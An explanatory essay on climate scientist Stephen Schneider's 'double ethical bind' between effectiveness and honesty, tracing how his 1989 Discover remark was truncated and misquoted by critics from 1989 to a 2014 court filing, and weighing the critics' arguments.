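# Stephen Schneider's "double ethical bind": effectiveness and honesty in warnings about climate and AI

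## What did Stephen Schneider say in 1989, and what prompted it?

The American climate scientist Stephen Schneider (1945–2010) used the term "double ethical bind" for a conflict he saw in his profession. Scientists have a duty to state every doubt about a finding, but as citizens they may also want the public to act on a danger, and they must reach the public through news media that leave almost no room for doubts. Schneider used the phrase in a journal editorial in 1988 and again in October 1989, in an interview with the popular-science magazine *Discover*. The interview made the phrase famous, largely because his opponents quoted part of what he said against him. People who now warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe face a version of the same conflict.

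Schneider was a climate modeler. He wrote computer programs that simulated the physics of air, oceans and sunlight, and ran them to see how the climate would respond to a change such as added carbon dioxide. According to *Stephen Schneider*, Santer and Ehrlich's 2014 memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, he earned a mechanical engineering degree at Columbia University in 1966 and a doctorate in plasma physics in 1971, then went to NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, where James Hansen was a contemporary. In 1972 he moved to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, where he still worked when he wrote the editorial and gave the interview. He left for Stanford University in 1992.

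In 1971 Schneider and Ishtiaque Rasool suggested in *Science* that fine particles in the air might cool the planet more than greenhouse gases warmed it. Better data and models reversed that result within a few years, and Schneider published the correction himself. In the late 1970s he and three colleagues studied the problem of signal and noise, or how large a warming has to grow before researchers can distinguish it from natural changes in the climate. He later worked on nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from burning cities would chill the Earth after a nuclear war. Early estimates had land temperatures in the northern hemisphere falling by 25 to 30 °C. Schneider's group at NCAR ran fuller models, and in 1988 he and Starley Thompson reported summer drops of 5 to 15 °C instead. Santer and Ehrlich cite this revision in answer to the charge of alarmism, that he knowingly or carelessly exaggerated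 dangers. Ehrlich was his colleague at Stanford and their memoir is warm, but their affection for him doesn't affect the revised estimates.

He also founded the journal *Climatic Change*, which first appeared in March 1977. He contributed to every report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, from the first in 1990 until his death. He and Richard Moss wrote the guidance on expressing uncertainty for the third report's authors.

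### The summer of 1988

In the spring and summer of 1988, drought spread over about a quarter of the United States, centered on the northern Great Plains. NASA Earth Observatory's *Physical Processes that Cause Drought* (2000) ranks it as North America's worst dry spell since the 1930s and puts the crop damage at an estimated $40 billion. Yellowstone National Park had the largest fire in its recorded history, according to AccuWeather's *1988 heat wave had people wondering whether 'God is against us'*.

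Hansen testified before a Senate committee on June 23, 1988, when the temperature in Washington was 98 °F. He said that the greenhouse effect "has been detected and is changing our climate now", as quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Coping with Change*. The greenhouse effect is the trapping of heat by carbon dioxide and other gases, but at the time people mostly used the term for the extra warming from burning coal, oil and gas. Part of Hansen's evidence was that the first five months of 1988 were the hottest on record.

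The Los Angeles Times, in *‘Greenhouse Effect’* (1988), described the news coverage that followed. Eighteen days after the testimony, *Newsweek* put the greenhouse effect on its cover. The morning television shows took it up, and David Brinkley of ABC gave it part of a Sunday program that normally covered politics. Press interest had grown abruptly. Three years earlier, when the World Resources Institute, a policy research group, released a report on tropical forests, its head of media relations found that most reporters turned it down because the United States had no tropical forests. Now reporters were calling her. Time's *Talking About the Weather* describes television forecasters explaining the greenhouse effect through strained smiles as part of their forecasts.

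The greenhouse effect had drawn brief press attention before. The American Institute of Physics history *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) dates the first front-page story on it in the *New York Times* to 1981, when a survey found that 38 percent of American adults had heard or read of it. By 1984 coverage was falling again. A sociological study, *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992), argues that scientists' claims drew little public attention until the drought scared people, and that audiences became less receptive as concern about the drought wore off. If that is right, scientists got a hearing because of the weather and had no control over when.

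One summer's weather is poor evidence about climate. A climate trend is a change over many years in the average weather, or in the odds of different kinds of weather. A region's weather varies widely from year to year even when the average doesn't change, so it will occasionally have a very hot summer whether or not the climate is warming.

One hot summer is only weak evidence that the climate has warmed, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a summer as hot as 1988 comes one year in ten in the old climate and one year in five in a warmer one. Someone who thought the two climates equally likely, and then lived through one such summer, should raise the probability that the climate has warmed from one-half to two-thirds. Thirty summers would give stronger evidence, since the old climate would produce about three hot ones and the warmer climate about six. But if each year is independent of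 the last, the old climate would still produce five or more hot summers roughly one time in six. Schneider had worked on this signal-and-noise problem, and he liked to explain it to lay audiences with loaded dice.

The 1988 drought also had a good natural explanation. In *Origins of the 1988 North American drought* (1988), published in *Science*, researchers from NCAR and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration traced it to unusual sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific. Cold water along the equator, with warmer water to the north, displaced a belt of tropical storms. The shift in heating from those storms could set up a chain of atmospheric waves that reached across North America and pushed the jet stream northward. The researchers thought this kind of natural variation was most likely the primary cause. Later work, which NASA Earth Observatory's *Remembering the Drought of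 1988* summarizes, also pointed to the Pacific, and in particular to a strong La Niña, the cold phase of its natural cycle. Lyon and Dole (1995), in *A comparative study of the intense summer heat wave/droughts*, found abnormal atmospheric wave patterns in the early stages of both the 1988 event and a similar one in 1980.

None of this was evidence against the greenhouse effect itself. The Los Angeles Times reported that scientists disagreed about whether it had caused that year's heat, but that most of them expected significant warming in the long run whatever anyone did. A viewer who watched footage of dead corn followed by a diagram of the atmosphere could easily have taken these two claims for one.

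The long-run claim was uncertain in a less familiar way. A frequency such as "one year in ten" can be counted from a long enough record, but there was no record of how often doubling a planet's carbon dioxide dries out its farmland, because there is only one such planet and the doubling had not happened. A scientist who gives odds on it is stating a subjective probability, a degree of belief based on evidence, physics and judgment. *Stephen Schneider and the “Double Ethical Bind” of Climate Change Communication* (Curry, 2011) reproduces Schneider's later explanation that scientists are often unsure how strongly the parts of a complex system act on one another, so they have to make judgments about those connections that rest on subjective assumptions. An honest statement of such odds needs caveats, which take time to say.

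### The editorial in *Climatic Change*

Schneider reacted to the summer in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (1988), an editorial of under three pages in his own journal. He had argued for years that human emissions could bring large, probably unprecedented climatic change by the middle of the 21st century. He admitted to some pleasure at seeing the idea reach the public, but the way it did so spoiled most of that pleasure.

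Schneider complained that, with few exceptions, the stories had very little science in them. They showed ruined crops, dry rivers and burning forests, and typically explained the warming with a ten-second graphic of yellow arrows of sunlight coming down and fewer red arrows of heat getting out. The better reports mentioned a debate over whether anyone could tie one year's weather to a global trend. Schneider himself pointed to the displaced jet stream and to his NCAR colleague Kevin Trenberth's suspicion that cold Pacific water had displaced it. Some reporters asked whether a warming of about 0.7 °C over the past century proved that the effect of rising carbon dioxide had appeared in the temperature record. But most of the coverage, especially on television, gave the audience no way to tell what researchers broadly accepted from what they regarded as speculation. He thought the link between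 local heat and global warming gained credibility "simply from its repeated assertion".

He also had a practical worry, which was that the next summer might well be cold and wet. If it was, climate scientists could lose the public's interest and, he feared, "some of our credibility as well". The random variation in weather that had produced a hot summer could also produce a cool one, and people who had accepted the first as proof would have equal reason to take the second as disproof. So the editorial that introduced the double ethical bind was in good part a complaint that the public was hearing too few doubts about a claim that helped Schneider's own cause.

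He then asked how scientists should talk in public about something as complicated as detecting a greenhouse signal, and answered that they faced a "double ethical bind". One side of the bind was loyalty to the scientific method, which requires scientists to test ideas repeatedly and watch for false ones. In public, scientists who follow it include many caveats and state clearly what nobody knows yet.

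On the other side he put the wish to make the world better, for instance by limiting the harm from rapid climatic change. Acting on that wish means promoting one's own view of the world, and he thought scientists who did so were ethically required to first state their values openly and then work to promote them. This promotion is usually called advocacy, which means publicly urging a course of action rather than reporting what is true or likely. Schneider explicitly distinguished the two. In his view, the claim that the evidence of 1988 was already strong enough to justify cutting emissions and the claim that governments should wait for more were both value judgments, not testable hypotheses.

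The two sides conflict on television. Schneider noted that a twenty-second spot on a national program might reach 50 million Americans but leaves no time for hedged statements, and that nobody influences the public without getting into the media. Promoting concern therefore "usually means offering few caveats and uncertainties", at least for a scientist who wants coverage. He described the bind as "groping to find the balance between being effective and being honest". He offered no formula for the balance because he saw it, like other ethical questions, as an uneasy trade-off among worthy values that conflict.

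Curry quotes the communication scholar Chris Russill, who gives the two requirements as being honest about one's values and accepting that anyone promoting concern has to accommodate the media as they are. In Schneider's slightly different wording, the second requirement is only to make the effort, and the limits of television come in afterwards as an obstacle to it. Russill's version makes accommodating the media part of the duty itself, which Schneider didn't do.

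Curry, a climate scientist who is often critical of the IPCC, argues that the bind arises only for scientists who try to influence the public and policy, and not for a researcher who tells a reporter about a new result. The text of 1988 mostly supports her, since the second side of the conflict begins with the wish to reduce harm. Schneider later described the bind more broadly. In a reply to a critic in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, Schneider (1996) blamed a "soundbite" process that puts everyone who ventures into the popular media in the bind. He has a point too, because twenty seconds leaves as little room for caveats in a plain finding as in a plea for action, though an advocate also has a motive to accept losing them.

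Schneider did not think scientists could escape the bind by staying silent. He warned that those who found it distasteful to look for plain words and familiar metaphors were leaving the job to others, and would be partly to blame if they disliked the result. AIP's history describes a few scientists in the 1980s who had learned that a senator might brush off a visiting academic but would listen to one he had seen on television, and who wrote short, roughly accurate lines for journalists to use. Colleagues who were stricter about precision were disgusted, and one respected scientist publicly accused others of publishing "fiction". According to that history, Schneider's remarks about the bind were partly an answer to peers who disliked how he dealt with the public.

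### The *Discover* passage

The more famous version came a year later. In 1996 Schneider cited its source as an article by J. Schell in *Discover*, October 1989, pages 45 to 48. Jonathan Schell was best known for *The Fate of the Earth*, his 1982 book on nuclear war. An Inclusive Litany (1994), which reprints the remark, gives the subject of his article as global warming. Schneider's own book for general readers, *Global Warming: Are We Entering the Greenhouse Century?*, also came out in October 1989.

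Copies of the paragraph differ in small ways. The version that Schneider reprinted in 1996 has "climatic change", "broadbased support" and "entails getting loads of media coverage". Curry's copy is the same except that "broad based" is two words. An Inclusive Litany has "climate change" and hyphenates "broad-based". *Quote-mining Stephen Schneider* (2016) and ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) both have "means" instead of "entails". The 2016 piece also drops a "the" before "doubts" and dates the interview to 1988, the year of the editorial. These look like copying errors, and none changes the paragraph's meaning, though other people later made changes that do. Schneider's reprint is the best choice for a standard text because it comes from the speaker and gives a page reference.

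The passage printed in *Discover* is nine sentences long. Schneider began by saying that scientists are "ethically bound to the scientific method", which he compared to a witness's oath to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. Besides not lying, they must therefore include all the doubts, along with "the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts".

On the other hand, Schneider said, scientists are also human beings, and like most people they want the world to be a better place. In this context, he said, that means working to reduce the risk of "potentially disastrous climatic change". "Potentially" is worth keeping in any paraphrase, because he was describing a risk, not forecasting a disaster.

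Schneider went on to say that to reduce the risk, scientists need broad support and have to "capture the public's imagination", which "of course" entails a great deal of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he continued, along with simplified, dramatic statements and "little mention of any doubts we might have". Critics seized on this last sentence, which presents these practices as what scientists have to do to get the coverage, and through it the support. The "we" includes Schneider. "Have to" can describe a pressure that someone resents or a task that someone accepts, and the sentence alone doesn't show which he meant.

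He then said that scientists often find themselves in this "double ethical bind", which no formula will solve. The scary scenarios are one half of the bind. Each scientist, he said, has to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". He spoke of a balance, as he had in 1988, and did not say that a scientist must choose one and give up the other.

Schneider's closing sentence is "I hope that means being both." The word "that" must refer to the right balance or to deciding on it, and the two readings mean much the same. He expressed a hope, which is weaker than a rule or a claim that being both effective and honest is always possible, but it shows which balance he wanted.

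Schneider did not define "effective" or "honest" in the interview. In 1996 he described being honest as covering all the caveats in depth, and being effective as presenting all the plausible threats. The first definition closely fits the opening sentence of the passage. The second is harder to find there, because the middle sentences are about winning support and coverage, and a full list of plausible threats would need air time just as a full list of doubts would.

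The interview makes the same argument as the 1988 editorial more briefly and vividly, but it leaves out some important points. In the editorial, promoting concern "usually" meant giving few caveats, and this applied only to those who wanted coverage. In *Discover*, scientists "have to" supply the scary scenarios, a phrase the editorial doesn't contain. The interview also omits the requirement to admit one's values openly, the mention of twenty-second spots as a source of the pressure, and the fear that scientists would lose credibility after a cold summer. The hope in the closing sentence does have a precedent in the editorial. Near the end of that piece, Schneider reproached colleagues who turned away from attempts "to communicate honestly and effectively in public", treating honesty and effectiveness as parts of a single task.

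## How did climate skeptics come to quote the remark as proof of alarmism?

The closing sentence is only six words long in a passage of about 170, so it is easy to leave out. Climate skeptics (here, public critics of mainstream findings on human-caused warming or on its seriousness) began omitting it within months of the interview. Many of them also dropped the opening, where Schneider compares a scientist's duty to a witness's oath. With these parts removed, Schneider seemed to be telling his colleagues to frighten the public and keep their doubts to themselves. This is quote mining, which means quoting someone out of context so that they appear to say something else. Two versions of the quotation also contain words that Schneider never said.

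### The *Detroit News* and the first cuts

The *Detroit News* attacked Schneider in an editorial in 1989, the year of the interview. *Quote-mining Stephen Schneider* sets the newspaper's shortened version of his remark beside the full passage.

The newspaper kept the statement that scientists are ethically bound to the scientific method, but cut Schneider's explanation that this meant telling the whole truth and including all the doubts. The editorial then kept his remark that scientists are human beings too, omitted the sentence about wanting a better world and reducing the risk of climatic change, and resumed at the need for broad support. It ran the sentences about media coverage and scary scenarios in full. It then omitted the sentence containing "double ethical bind", kept the one about balancing effectiveness and honesty, and ended the quotation there.

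These cuts remove about 80 words, nearly half the passage, and change its meaning. In the original, "To do that we need to get some broadbased support" refers back to reducing the risk of climatic change. In the newspaper's version, the preceding sentence is about scientists being human, so "that" has nothing to refer to and the scientists appear to want publicity for its own sake. Cutting the explanation of the oath does more harm. Schneider had just said that honesty requires a scientist to include every doubt, which is why making "little mention" of doubts puts him in the bind he names in the next sentence. Without that explanation, readers see the advice but not the conflict. Later writers reproduce the shortened text without ellipses to show that anything is missing.

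When a blogger sent Schneider this same text in 2009 and asked where it came from, he replied by email that it was "a major misquote" because the newspaper had left out both the ending and the context. He had also put the full passage on his Stanford website, with an introduction complaining that people had used selected lines for over a decade as "proof" that he exaggerated environmental threats. DeSmog, a website that tracks and criticizes opponents of climate science, reproduces that introduction.

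The copy on Schneider's website has "means" and "climate change", unlike his 1996 reprint, so a critic who used either wording didn't necessarily alter the passage.

A compilation of quotations dated August 1994 cut the passage differently. The compiler kept the whole opening, from the promise to tell the truth through the line about making little mention of doubts, but left out the double ethical bind, the balance between being effective and being honest, and Schneider's hope of being both. The compiler also called Schneider a former proponent of global cooling and placed the passage beside remarks by two journalists and the politician Timothy Wirth, who had said that acting on global warming would be right even if the theory was wrong. Readers who saw these remarks together would probably think that Schneider, too, was admitting to a strategy.

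### Julian Simon's invented words

Julian Simon was a business professor at the University of Maryland who argued that almost every measure of human welfare was improving and would continue to improve. In November 1995, he debated Schneider on *Lateline*, an Australian television program, about his offer to bet against environmental pessimists. Schneider later said that Simon accused him during the debate of advocating exaggeration and quoted part of the *Discover* passage as evidence. The program did not broadcast that segment. Schneider said he told Simon during the debate that the quotation was partial and seriously out of context.

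Four months later the quotation appeared in print with an addition. In *Resources and Population*, an article in the March 1996 issue of the American Physical Society's newspaper *APS News*, Simon answered the physicist Bob Park, who had asked whether warnings of doom might have helped produce a better environment. Simon wrote that people who warn of real trouble do help, and that he criticized mistaken warnings only when the person giving them was willfully ignorant or dishonest. He said some forecasts were "knowingly exaggerated or false", then quoted Schneider as saying, "Scientist should consider stretching the truth to get some broad base support".

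The first six of those words are not in the *Discover* passage. They replace Schneider's "To do that we need". Schneider had said that scientists needed public support, and Simon made him appear to recommend dishonesty as the way to get it. The rest of the quotation is mostly genuine. It includes the media coverage and the scary scenarios, replaces the sentence about the double ethical bind with an ellipsis, and ends with the balance between being effective and being honest. Simon cut the closing sentence without marking the cut. He also gave no source or date and introduced a seven-year-old remark with "says", so a physicist reading the article had no easy way to check it.

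Even if it were accurate, the quotation would also be too little evidence for Simon's claim that some forecasts were knowingly exaggerated. Simon named no forecast of Schneider's and compared none with what happened. Instead of an example, he used a remark about how scientists deal with the media.

After the March issue had gone to print, Simon told the editor that the statement about stretching the truth was incorrect. The Australian economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005) on the group blog Crooked Timber, wrote in *Google and the quote doctors* that Schneider "forced" Simon "to retract the fabrication". Schneider's reply mentions only that Simon notified the editor, not why, so it is unclear whether anyone forced him.

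*APS News* printed that reply in August 1996, with an editor's note explaining that the newspaper had offered Schneider the space after publishing "an erroneous quote attributed to him". Schneider reproduced the full passage, with the portions Simon had quoted in italics and the invented words in square brackets where Simon had used them. He said that what Simon now called the correct quotation was still a misrepresentation, because removing the invented words did not restore the context. He added that people who used the passage against him almost always left out the last line, the phrase "double ethical bind" and his proposed ways out of the bind.

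Nobody involved explained where the invented words came from. DeSmog says that Simon lied. He did print a false quotation, and by Schneider's account he had heard an objection to the partial one months before. But that objection was about missing context, and the invented words may have begun as a mistake. They come immediately before "to get some broad base support", where a writer would normally introduce a quotation. Somebody may have written them as a summary of Schneider, outside the quotation marks, and a later copyist may have moved the marks. This is a guess, and it wouldn't excuse printing the quotation without checking it.

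### From Lomborg's book to the British press

Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, used the passage in *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, his 2001 book arguing that environmentalists had painted too dark a picture of the world. John Q reports that Lomborg quoted a shortened version in the main text and the whole passage in a footnote. DeSmog cites the book's preface as a sign that Simon inspired Lomborg. If Lomborg did first see the quotation in Simon's work, he evidently found a better version later.

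*The Economist* liked Lomborg's book, and in 2002 it used the passage against Schneider, one of the scientists who had criticized the book in *Scientific American*. The magazine began its quotation at "human beings", leaving out the duty to include all doubts. It kept the wish for a better world, replaced the part about climate risk with an ellipsis, and stopped after the sentence about balance, omitting the closing sentence. It then added its own paraphrase, that scientists should in public "strike a balance between telling the truth and telling necessary lies". The magazine invented nothing in the quotation itself, but it introduced the word "lies", and a reader who sees the paraphrase right after the shortened quotation can easily remember the two as one.

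A few months later Schneider gave scientists a lecture on the risks of advocacy. He warned them that one risk was opponents distorting their words, and he showed them the *Economist* editorial and then the full passage. A journalist at the magazine who attended the lecture wrote after his death in 2010 that she was sorry about the editorial. She had played no part in it and said she was not speaking for *The Economist*.

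The shortest version in use at the time was a single sentence. *The Method of Lies vs. the Method of Truth* (2002), a post on an academic weblog, pointed readers to an article that quoted only the line about scary scenarios, dramatic statements and little mention of doubts. The post noted in parentheses that the quotation was "unsourced" but still repeated it as a description of how environmental scientists manipulate the media.

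In *No grey areas in a green's world*, in the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, Bunting (2003) wrote that hundreds of publications had repeated the quotation, "ranging from The Economist to www.taxidermy.net". Because there were so many versions, he chose Simon's as an example. It contained invented words, and *APS News* had corrected it seven years earlier. Bunting immediately told his readers that the quotation was false.

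Schneider also told Bunting in his defense that the middle of the passage was a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media. He criticized environmental campaigners much as his opponents might have, saying that groups like Greenpeace "very often grab the worst case" and that some greens "want to scare the hell out of you". At the Kyoto climate conference in 1997, he had thought industry groups were the ones misleading people, by claiming that action would send unemployment spiraling. At the Hague conference in 2000, he thought it was the greens. He made these remarks fourteen years after the *Discover* interview, so they can't settle what he meant in 1989, but they fit badly with his reputation as a man who recommended scaring people.

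In 2005, two years after printing Bunting's correction, the same newspaper published a piece by the sociologist Frank Furedi. He wrote that Schneider "justified the distortion of evidence" and supported this with two fragments of the remark. In the first, scientists need to capture the public imagination "because" they are human beings. In the second, they have to offer scary scenarios, make simplified statements and say little about their doubts. Furedi's text had "because" inside the quotation marks, but Schneider had not used the word. The fragments also left out the word "dramatic" and Schneider's references to scientists' duty to tell the truth, the risk of climate change, the double ethical bind, the need to find a balance, and his hope of being both effective and honest.

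John Q worked out where this version came from by comparing mistakes, since two writers who make the same odd changes in the same places almost certainly share a source. Furedi's misquotations, omissions and ellipses matched those in a February 2005 *Guardian* article by the British politician Dick Taverne. The link between Furedi and Taverne is fairly strong, but the earlier links are weaker. John Q says he is guessing that Taverne worked from *The Economist*, which he thinks had taken the quotation from Lomborg. The guess fits the texts, because *The Economist* and Furedi both begin at "human beings". Lomborg had printed the passage in full in a footnote, so if the guess is right, it lost more words each time someone copied it.

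A commenter under John Q's post objected that it made too much of some ellipses. Furedi's article ran to about 1,800 words and also covered stalking, child abuse, vaccines, super-volcanoes and kidney theft, and its argument about fear did not depend on Schneider. That is a reasonable defense of the article as a whole, but not of its charge against Schneider, because Furedi used the two fragments to support his claim that a named scientist had justified distorting evidence.

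### The court filing of 2014

In 2014 the invented words appeared in a court filing that cited Schneider's own correction as the source. The Energy & Environment Legal Institute, an American group, was trying to obtain the emails of climate scientists, including Jonathan Overpeck and Malcolm Hughes of the University of Arizona. DeSmog transcribes the relevant page from a reply brief dated August 28 and attributes it to Schnare and Riches. They introduced the passage as Schneider's "now infamous suggestion to his colleagues, including Drs. Overpeck and Hughes". Schneider had made the remark to a popular magazine, but they presented it as advice to two of the scientists whose emails the group wanted, presumably to suggest that the emails might show them following it.

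The brief quotes nearly the whole remark, including the oath to tell the truth, the doubts and caveats, the wish for a better world, the risk of climatic change and even the "double ethical bind". But a sentence in the middle reads, "To do that scientists should consider stretching the truth to get some broadbased support". The quotation ends with the balance between being effective and honest. A footnote cites Schneider's 1996 reply in *APS News*.

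In that reply the invented words appear in brackets between "we need" and "to get". Deleting only the brackets would leave the nonsensical "To do that we need Scientists should consider stretching the truth". To get the text in the brief, someone also had to lowercase the "S", cut "we need" and leave off the last sentence. The most innocent explanation is that whoever copied the passage thought the brackets marked words an editor had substituted for the speaker's, as brackets usually do, and tidied the grammar to match. But anyone who read the sentences on either side would have seen Schneider explain, just before the passage, that the brackets marked what he did not say, and complain, just after it, about people who omit the last line. According to the footnote, one of the two emphases in the quotation was in the original. DeSmog identifies that emphasis as the one on the invented words,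 and objects that neither the emphasis nor the words were in the original.

The loss of Schneider's italics made things slightly worse. He had used them to mark the genuine words Simon quoted, but they disappeared at some point in the society's handling of the text, so only the brackets now separate Schneider's words from the invented ones.

### The versions compared

The table lists the main shortened or altered versions by date, with two complete printings in the last row. Word counts are rounded to the nearest ten.

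| Version | Words kept, of about 170 | Kept | Cut | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detroit News*, 1989 | 90 | Loyalty to the scientific method; human beings; support and coverage; scary scenarios; balance | What that loyalty requires; better world and climate risk; double ethical bind; closing sentence | Nothing of substance |
| Compilation of August 1994 | 130 | Everything up to the scary scenarios and missing doubts | Double ethical bind; balance; closing sentence | "any doubts we might have" became "the doubts that we may have" |
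| Simon, March 1996 | 60 | Support and coverage; scary scenarios; balance | Duty to include doubts; human beings; better world and climate risk; double ethical bind; closing sentence | "Scientist should consider stretching the truth" |
| *The Economist*, 2002 | 90 | Human beings; better world; support and coverage; scary scenarios; balance | Duty to include doubts; climate risk; double ethical bind; closing sentence | Nothing inside the quotation; "necessary lies" in the comment on it |
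| *The Method of Lies vs. the Method of Truth*, 2002 | 20 | Scary scenarios and missing doubts | Everything else | Nothing |
| Furedi, 2005 | 40 | Human beings; public imagination; scary scenarios and missing doubts | Everything else | "Because" added; "dramatic" dropped |
| Court filing, 2014 | 160 | Nearly everything | "we need"; closing sentence | "scientists should consider stretching the truth" |
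| Curry, 2011, and Schneider, August 1996 | 170 | Everything | Nothing | Nothing in Curry; the invented words in brackets in Schneider |

The court filing quotes more of Schneider's words than any other hostile version, but it misrepresents him more seriously than the weblog's single sentence does.

### How each kind of change works

Cutting the end of the quotation is the easiest change to make and the hardest for a reader to notice. Under the usual conventions, a quotation can stop at a full stop without an ellipsis, so no punctuation shows that another sentence followed. The *Detroit News*, Simon and *The Economist* all printed the 17 words about balance, and the closing sentence is only six words long, so lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting it. That sentence gives Schneider's own view of the right balance. Without it, readers have to guess his view, and he sounds as if he thinks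 scientists may trade away honesty for effect.

*Quote-mining Stephen Schneider* recalls that during Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made sure his enemies could not use any single sentence of his against him. Schneider's line about scary scenarios fails that test badly, and the hope that would have qualified it comes three sentences later.

Cutting the frame removes the opening sentences that set up the conflict. Saving space is a more plausible reason for a newspaper writer to make this cut, because the sentences about the oath and the better world total more than 70 words. But the cut changes how a reader takes "we have to". After a sentence saying that scientists must include all their doubts, "we have to" make little mention of doubts describes a second, conflicting demand. Without that sentence, it reads as an instruction. Keeping the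 frame was not enough to protect Schneider, however. The 1994 compiler kept all of it but ended the quotation at the line about making little mention of doubts, which made Schneider seem to have settled the conflict in favor of the second demand.

People can argue about whether a shortened quotation is a fair summary, but anyone with the original can see that Schneider never said the inserted words. Even on a harsh reading, the genuine passage contains only simplification, drama and silence about doubts, and readers must decide for themselves whether those amount to dishonesty. With the invented words added, Schneider appears to admit dishonesty outright. In the court filing, those words contradict the opening sentence, where he promises the whole truth. Simon had cut that promise, so his version contained no such contradiction to alert readers.

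Copying from a correction is a stranger route, and it depended on the original being hard to find. As far as John Q could tell in 2005, the *Discover* article was not online, and a reader had to give him its title, "Our fragile earth", and its page numbers. Schneider's own reply was on the web and included the whole passage, so it was an obvious place to copy from. But it also included the invented words, which Schneider had put in brackets within the genuine text to show what Simon had done. This was clear to anyone who read the whole reply, but someone who wanted only the quotation could make the invented words look genuine by deleting the brackets. Schneider could have avoided this by printing the passage without the insertion and describing the insertion separately.

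John Q argued that Schneider's opponents were doing what they accused him of. In his account, they believed Schneider was dangerous, but their best evidence came with qualifications, so they took out the simple, dramatic part and used it to capture the public's imagination. The comparison fits writers who had the full text and cut it. Those who copied from one another were careless instead. John Q himself says that hardly any of them checked the original, and those who had never seen the closing sentence did not decide to suppress it.

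### How widely each version spread

The cut versions reached a Detroit newspaper, a physicists' newspaper, a London magazine, the *Guardian* and an American court. In 2010 someone reported seeing the quotation in letters to South African newspapers. The blogger who wrote to Schneider in 2009 had found the *Detroit News* text in a YouTube comment, twenty years after the editorial. She searched for the exact words and got thousands of hits, all in blogs or newspaper editorials.

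Her figure in the thousands and Bunting's in the hundreds don't measure how many people any version reached or persuaded. A search engine counts pages that copy the quotation to attack Schneider along with pages that copy it to correct the attack, and several of the pages defending him reprint the cut text in full. It also counts repeated copies of one article, and it counts a popular newspaper the same as a little-read blog. Bunting did not say how he arrived at his figure, and he combined the different versions.

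The spread of the invented words is less well documented. They were in print in March 1996, still circulating in 2003 and in a court filing in 2014, so the correction did not end their use. How many of the hundreds or thousands of copies included them is unknown. It is also unclear who first used the passage against Schneider. *Bogus quote yet again* (2005), a variant of John Q's post, calls Simon's use the first hostile one, while the Crooked Timber post calls it only an early one. The *Detroit News* had used the passage against Schneider years before Simon's *APS News* article.

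The full passage also circulated, and some critics shared it. Lomborg included it in his footnote. Curry, who is often critical of the IPCC, printed it in 2011, including the closing sentence, and told her readers that Schneider's web essay on the media was "well worth reading". John Q put it at the end of his post so that readers could judge the cuts. Several did, and the first commenter saw "no substantial differences between the cut up quote and the original".

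## Do the critics have a point once the whole passage is read?

The full *Discover* passage shows that Schneider's opponents misquoted him, but it doesn't show that what he said was right. A critic can still use it to make a decent case against him.

Critics could start with the word "so". Schneider says that scientists want to reduce a risk, that this takes public support and media coverage, and "so we have to" offer scary scenarios. When someone endorses a goal and then lists what it takes to get there, listeners normally assume he is prepared to do those things. If Schneider had only wanted to describe a pressure, he could have said that reporters push scientists toward scary scenarios. He said "we" instead, and didn't add that he refused.

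The word "balance" is also a problem, because balancing honesty against effectiveness treats honesty as one good among others, so that a large enough gain in effectiveness might justify a small loss of honesty. If honesty were treated as a limit instead, a scientist would first rule out every dishonest statement and then pick the most effective one left. Schneider's own comparison to a witness's oath strengthens this objection, because no court would accept a witness who tried to balance keeping the oath against winning the case.

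Schneider's closing sentence, in which he hopes for both effectiveness and honesty, helps him less than his defenders suppose. People hope for things they don't control, such as good weather, but a scientist can decide to be honest. Since a scientist can't decide to be effective, the natural reading is probably that Schneider hoped honest statements would also be effective. But he didn't say what a scientist should do when they aren't, and critics are entitled to ask.

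Simon had an argument that doesn't depend on his misquotation. He wrote that no evidence showed false warnings of doom to be beneficial on balance. This is a sound point about the burden of proof, because anyone who gives up some honesty for effect ought to have evidence that the effect will come. But it applies to Schneider only if the scary scenarios were false, and a scenario describes something that might happen. If a scientist correctly gives a disaster a one-in-ten chance, it will still fail to happen nine times in ten. A lack of evidence that false warnings help also doesn't show that they do harm.

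Curry is a more interesting critic, because she printed the whole passage and did not accuse Schneider of lying. She commended him for pressing the IPCC to deal with uncertainty. But she thinks advocacy by scientists can backfire on both the scientist and the policy. She argues that much of the political organization of climate skepticism was a response to tactics that Schneider, Hansen and the British scientist John Houghton used in the 1980s and early 1990s. She also thinks Schneider's approach led the field to rely too much on expert judgment and an elite consensus. In her view, this left it vulnerable in 2009, when climate scientists' emails became public in what became known as Climategate.

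Her historical claim is hard to check because she names no tactic that set off a particular skeptical campaign. The *Detroit News* attacked Schneider within months of the interview, which fits her account, but it was only one newspaper. She also calls the double ethical bind "a coping strategy for scientist/advocates", which confuses the predicament with the response to it. Russill, whose paper she was discussing, had used the phrase for Schneider's ways of dealing with the bind.

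### What Schneider said he meant

In his 1996 reply, Schneider said that in the interview he had been decrying "soundbite science and journalism". He explained that the media gave nobody enough time to be honest, by which he meant covering all the caveats, or effective, by which he meant covering all the plausible threats. He said he disapproved of the idea that the ends justify the means and had campaigned against it.

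On this account, being "effective" and being "honest" are both about completeness, and scientists lose some of each for lack of time. Suppose a scientist speaks 50 words in a twenty-second spot and has four plausible threats and four caveats to mention, at ten words each. All eight would take thirty-two seconds. Only five will fit, so every threat she adds pushes out a caveat. Striking a balance then means dividing up the time, which she can do without saying anything false.

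This explanation would answer the objection to "balance", but it only partly fits what Schneider said in 1989. A speaker who was only short of time would drop some threats along with some doubts, whereas the scientists in the *Discover* passage keep the scary scenarios and drop the doubts. Capturing the public's imagination is also a matter of persuasion, even when a speaker has more time. Schneider offered this explanation seven years later, while defending himself against a hostile article.

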